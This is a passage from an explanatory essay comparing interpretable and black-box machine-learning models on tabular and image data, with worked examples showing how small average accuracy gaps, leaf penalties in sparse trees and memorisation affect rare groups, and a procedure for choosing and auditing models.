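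*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026), the broadest study of readable models, tested 16 methods on 216 data sets, 79 of which were two-class classification tasks. EBM had a slight lead in classification and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the others had no stable order. The characteristics of a data set, such as its size, were little help in predicting which method would do best. The study can guide a choice among readable models, but it included no black boxes, so it doesn't show what a developer gives up by using a readable model instead of a black box.

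Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, did include black boxes. One was TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. Such a model has already trained on a large number of other tables, and it classifies a new case by processing it together with labelled examples. The table gives average accuracy on four collections of data sets:

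| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ (partly readable) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| EBM (readable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

EBM was close to CatBoost on three of the four collections but trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Interpretable models may therefore have caught up with boosted trees but now trail newer black boxes. These comparisons used at most 1,600 training rows, and the gap may be smaller with more data. In the heart-disease study, which had 88,413 people in its test set alone, an earlier version of TabICL scored only 0.001 higher than EBM.

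TICL³, the new method in that study, recovers most of the difference. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2 to find up to 400 similar training cases and fits a simple linear correction to them. A person can see how much each feature added to the score, but not why the black box chose those cases. If a rare group makes up 1% of 1,600 training rows, at most 16 of the 400 cases can come from it, although the method gives closer matches more weight.

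Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL with a weighted average of training labels:

prediction = Σ w_i × y_i, where the weights w_i add up to 1

The label y_i is 1 or 0, and the weight is larger when the network's embeddings of training case i and the new case are more similar. This method, KernelICL, was right 82.88% of the time on 55 data sets, compared with 83.05% for a single copy of TabICL and 83.33% for an ensemble of copies.

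A person can see which training cases led to a prediction, but there may be too many to check. The weights were about as spread out as an equal average over 29% of the training set, or 290 cases out of 1,000. If only three of the 1,000 belong to a rare subtype, the others will outweigh them unless the three have much larger weights. A version that used only the five most similar cases is easier to inspect, and three matching examples could decide its prediction, but its average accuracy was only 81.28%. The embedding also remains a black box, so a person can't tell why two cases count as similar.

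XNNTab is a neural network whose internal features come with short written rules. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares it with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on seven data sets, and the gap between their scores varied widely. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes and so gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. XNNTab scored 0.752 against XGBoost's 0.750 for predicting which customers would leave a company, but 0.878 against 0.942 on Covertype, a much larger data set with several classes. XNNTab was also hard to read on Covertype, where an average prediction used 115 features, compared with about three on a spam data set.

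The written rules can be incomplete, which matters for small groups. In a model that predicts income, one feature responded strongly to 978 training cases. Its rule described women aged 18 or younger who worked few hours, but only 24% of those cases fit that description.

### Results on images

Evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on tabular data doesn't carry over to images, because individual pixels have no meaning that an interpretable model could use. For images, developers usually keep a deep network and make only its last steps interpretable. In the tests described earlier, a sparse final layer lowered a network's average accuracy only slightly, but concept bottleneck models did much worse than an ordinary network on the few images of waterbirds on land.

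A developer comparing an interpretable image model with a black box should train several of each, because comparing single networks can mislead. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes sets of image classifiers that statistical tests could not tell apart. In one set, for breast ultrasound, measured accuracy still differed by up to 16%. Models that did well on the validation images often did badly on the test images, and vice versa.

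### How a small average gap can hide a large one

None of these averages shows how the models did on rare groups. If a group makes up a share q of all cases, then:

overall gap = q × (gap on the group) + (1 − q) × (gap on everyone else)

KernelICL was 0.17 points less accurate overall than a single copy of TabICL. If the whole difference came from a group that makes up 0.5% of cases, KernelICL would be 34 points less accurate on that group (0.17 / 0.005). The gap on the group could be even larger if KernelICL did slightly better on the other cases, but KernelICL could also be more accurate than TabICL on the group.

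The argument from Rashomon sets also relies on overall accuracy, which can hide errors on rare cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a readable model can misclassify every case in a group that makes up 1% of the data and still belong to the same set as a black box that classifies them all correctly. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a readable model of similar overall accuracy exists, but that model may not do well on rare cases.

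Chang and colleagues compared two versions of EBM. The "dense" version used every feature in turn, while the sparse one repeatedly chose whichever feature reduced the error most. The table shows their loss, for which lower is better, on predictions of reoffending and of high income:

| Task and group | People in the data | Dense | Sparse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
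| Reoffending, Asian defendants | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Reoffending, Native American defendants | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Income, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Income, people listed as "other" race | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

As with a sparse final layer, keeping a feature that matters only to a small group does little to reduce the overall training loss. Removing race from the dense model of reoffending raised the overall loss by 0.1% but the loss for Asian defendants by 6.1%. This evidence is limited, because each test used 15% of the data, which would include only about five Asian defendants. One of the smallest groups also did better with the sparse model. Both models still had a lower loss on Asian defendants and on people listed as "other" than on the whole population, so predictions for these groups got worse but were still better than average.

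Results are more reliable for larger groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compares a random forest (a black box made of many decision trees) with logistic regression for predicting deaths in intensive care. The forest was better overall, with an AUC of 0.802 against 0.753. The gap was clearly larger than a margin set in advance in nine of 158 patient groups, eight of which were made up of patients with a heart diagnosis. Logistic regression predicted that 25% of the heart patients in its highest-risk tenth would die, but 40% did. The forest also predicted too few deaths in its highest-risk tenth (45%, against an actual 54%).

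The study could make the calculation for 156 groups, but only 57 of them had enough patients for a reliable comparison, and none of the groups defined by three features did. The ranking of groups also changed almost completely between two halves of the evaluation data. A developer can't assume that a readable model and a black box agree on a small group just because a test found no significant difference.

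Having many models with nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set, can also help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes programs that search such a set for a model with less disparity between groups. A developer could likewise search for the readable model with the highest accuracy on rare cases. The validation data would need to include many rare cases, because with only a handful, some models in a large set will score well by luck.

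Requiring a very small model leaves fewer options. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) reports that, in a test on salary predictions, stricter size limits narrowed the range of outcomes for men and women that could be achieved by models that performed almost equally well.

### Why a small tree may have no leaf for a rare group

For decision trees, the cost of simplicity follows from the training objective. Each branch of a tree ends in a leaf, which gives the same prediction to every case that reaches it. Hu and colleagues find the tree that minimises:

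objective = error rate + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ on each leaf keeps the tree small. Suppose a tree misclassifies every member of a group that makes up a share q of the data, and one more leaf would separate the group from the rest. At best, the new leaf classifies every member correctly, which lowers the error rate by q. The leaf also adds λ to the objective, so it is worth adding only if q is greater than λ.

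With λ = 0.01 and a group that makes up 0.5% of 10,000 cases, the calculation looks like this:

| Tree | Errors | Error rate | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 leaves, wrong on all 50 rare cases | 600 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| 9 leaves, right on all 50 rare cases | 550 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.145 |

The program will choose the first tree, even though the second makes 50 fewer errors. If separating the group takes two extra leaves that have no other benefit, q must exceed 2λ for the program to add them.

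Hu and colleagues prove a related result, that every leaf in an optimal tree must correctly classify at least a share λ of the training data. In their tree for predicting rearrest, λ was 0.005 and the data covered 7,215 people, so each leaf had to classify at least 37 of them correctly. Members of a smaller group can still get correct predictions if they share a leaf with similar cases that have the same label, but if the group needs a different prediction from its neighbours, it can't have its own leaf. The penalty rules out the smallest disjuncts in advance, whether they represent genuine rare cases or noise.

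One remedy is a smaller penalty. With λ = 0.004, the objectives in the example become 0.092 and 0.091, and the program selects the tree with the extra leaf. But λ applies to every leaf, so the tree may also grow elsewhere. Hu and colleagues show that an optimal tree has at most 1/(2λ) leaves, so lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.004 raises the limit from 50 to 125. Another remedy is to count each error on the rare group three times, which raises the group's share of the weighted data to about 1.5%. This keeps the tree small but requires group labels.

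Billa and colleagues found that the performance of optimal sparse trees was particularly sensitive to class imbalance, which fits this calculation, but they didn't test whether the leaf penalty was the cause.

### Memorising rare examples

Small models face a further difficulty if the only way to get some rare cases right is to memorise single training examples. Vitaly Feldman proposed this theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). An algorithm memorises an example when the trained model gets its label right but probably wouldn't have done so without training on it:

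memorisation = P(right, if trained with the example) − P(right, if trained without it)

The theory treats the data as a mixture of many subtypes, a few common and most of them rare. Some subtypes will appear only once in the training data. The algorithm can't tell whether such an example is a labelling mistake, a case that will almost never recur, or the only example so far of a subtype that will turn up again. If the data have a long tail of rare subtypes, enough of these examples belong to recurring subtypes that ignoring all of them is costly. Roughly:

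extra error = single examples the model gets wrong × average share of future cases from each one's subtype

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training cases are the only examples of their subtypes, and each subtype accounts for an average of 0.005% of future cases. A model that gets all 1,000 wrong will make errors on an extra 5% of future cases. If the subtypes were a hundred times rarer, the increase would be only 0.05%.

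The theory therefore depends on the kind of tail in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists the theory's assumptions: rare subtypes together make up a substantial share of the data, such as 5–10%, and few labels are wrong. Where many labels are wrong, as in some of the X-ray collections described earlier, memorising them could do more harm than good.

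Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image datasets. They trained many networks on random subsets of each dataset, then compared networks that had trained on a given image with those that hadn't. The networks memorised many unusual images as well as mislabelled ones. Removing the most strongly memorised images from the training data lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Accuracy on some test images also depended heavily on a single, similar training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

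A small decision tree can't memorise single examples in this way, because one example isn't enough to justify a leaf. An additive model without pair terms can't store an exception that depends on a combination of features. A nearest-neighbour model is also readable but doesn't have this limit, because it keeps all its training examples, and readers can see which ones it used. An expert can also add a rule for a rare subtype to a readable model, even if the data contain no examples of that subtype.

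Making a black box smaller can make it less accurate on rare cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed a large share of the connections from image networks. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the new errors were concentrated on a small set of images, many of them unusual. Developers often compress a network to run it on cheaper hardware, so they need to repeat the tests on rare groups afterwards. The result also suggests that a large network's spare capacity helps it classify rare cases, which fits Feldman's theory.

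### High accuracy from a shortcut

A black box's advantage on a rare group may disappear on new data if it comes from a shortcut. Suppose most of the undrained pneumothoraces in a collection come from one hospital, whose X-rays carry a distinctive label in the corner. A network could score well on this group by recognising the label, and the problem would appear only when another hospital used the network. An interpretable model with "hospital" as a feature would show how much it relied on the source of the image.

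Readable models also use shortcuts, and people can miss them. The sparse model of reoffending showed almost no effect of race. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model may have picked up the same information through correlated features, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial bias. They found the dense model better for exposing such patterns because each feature's effect was more likely to appear on its own curve. The sparsest model is therefore often the wrong choice for a developer looking for problems that affect small groups.

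### How to choose

A developer can start by training both kinds of model on the same data, with similar effort spent on tuning each, and testing them on the same rare cases. The most informative cases are those on which only one model is right. Suppose the results for 100 rare cases are:

| | Readable model right | Readable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 55 | 15 |
| Black box wrong | 7 | 23 |

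The black box is right on 70 of the 100 rare cases and the interpretable model on 62. On 22 cases only one model is right, and on 15 of those it is the black box. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that the black box is better, and the developer should collect more cases if the choice matters. At least some of them should come from a different source, such as another hospital, in case a shortcut explains the gap.

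The next consideration is how many errors people will correct in use, and how much harm the remaining ones do:

expected harm = Σ over groups of (number of errors × share left uncorrected × harm per error)

In the example, the black box makes 30 errors on the rare group and the readable model makes 38. If people correct 10% of the black box's errors, 27 remain. The readable model does better only if people correct more than 29% of its errors (1 − 27/38). A developer shouldn't assume they will, because people who could see the workings of the apartment-price model tended to correct it less on an unusual apartment. The developer has to measure the correction rate in a trial with the intended users. The comparison should also include common cases, on which either model may make many more errors in total.

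Being able to correct the model before it is used may be a stronger reason to choose a readable one. If an expert finds a wrong curve, as in the asthma case, one edit to that curve can change the predictions for every patient it applies to. This benefit is largest when there are too few rare cases to learn from but an expert knows what the answer should be. A black box has the advantage when the rare cases are varied, correctly labelled and hard to describe in a rule, especially if they are images.

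A developer who chooses the black box can still use the interpretable model to audit it. Chang and colleagues mention earlier work that used additive models to check black boxes for unfairness. One way is to train one additive model on the black box's predictions and another on the true labels, then compare their curves. If the black box predicts a lower risk at some value of a feature than the true labels support, the first model's curve will be lower there.

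The auditor is a post-hoc explanation, so it can misrepresent the black box. An auditor that matches the black box's predictions on 98% of cases might differ on every member of a group that makes up the other 2%. The developer should measure how well the auditor and the black box agree on each rare group before trusting the curves.

A readable model trained on the true labels can also run alongside the black box, with a person reviewing any case where the two disagree. In the example, reviewers would see 22 of the 100 rare cases. If they got all of them right, errors would fall from 30 to 23. Both models get the remaining 23 cases wrong, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty labels or had too few examples, so comparing the models can't reveal these errors.
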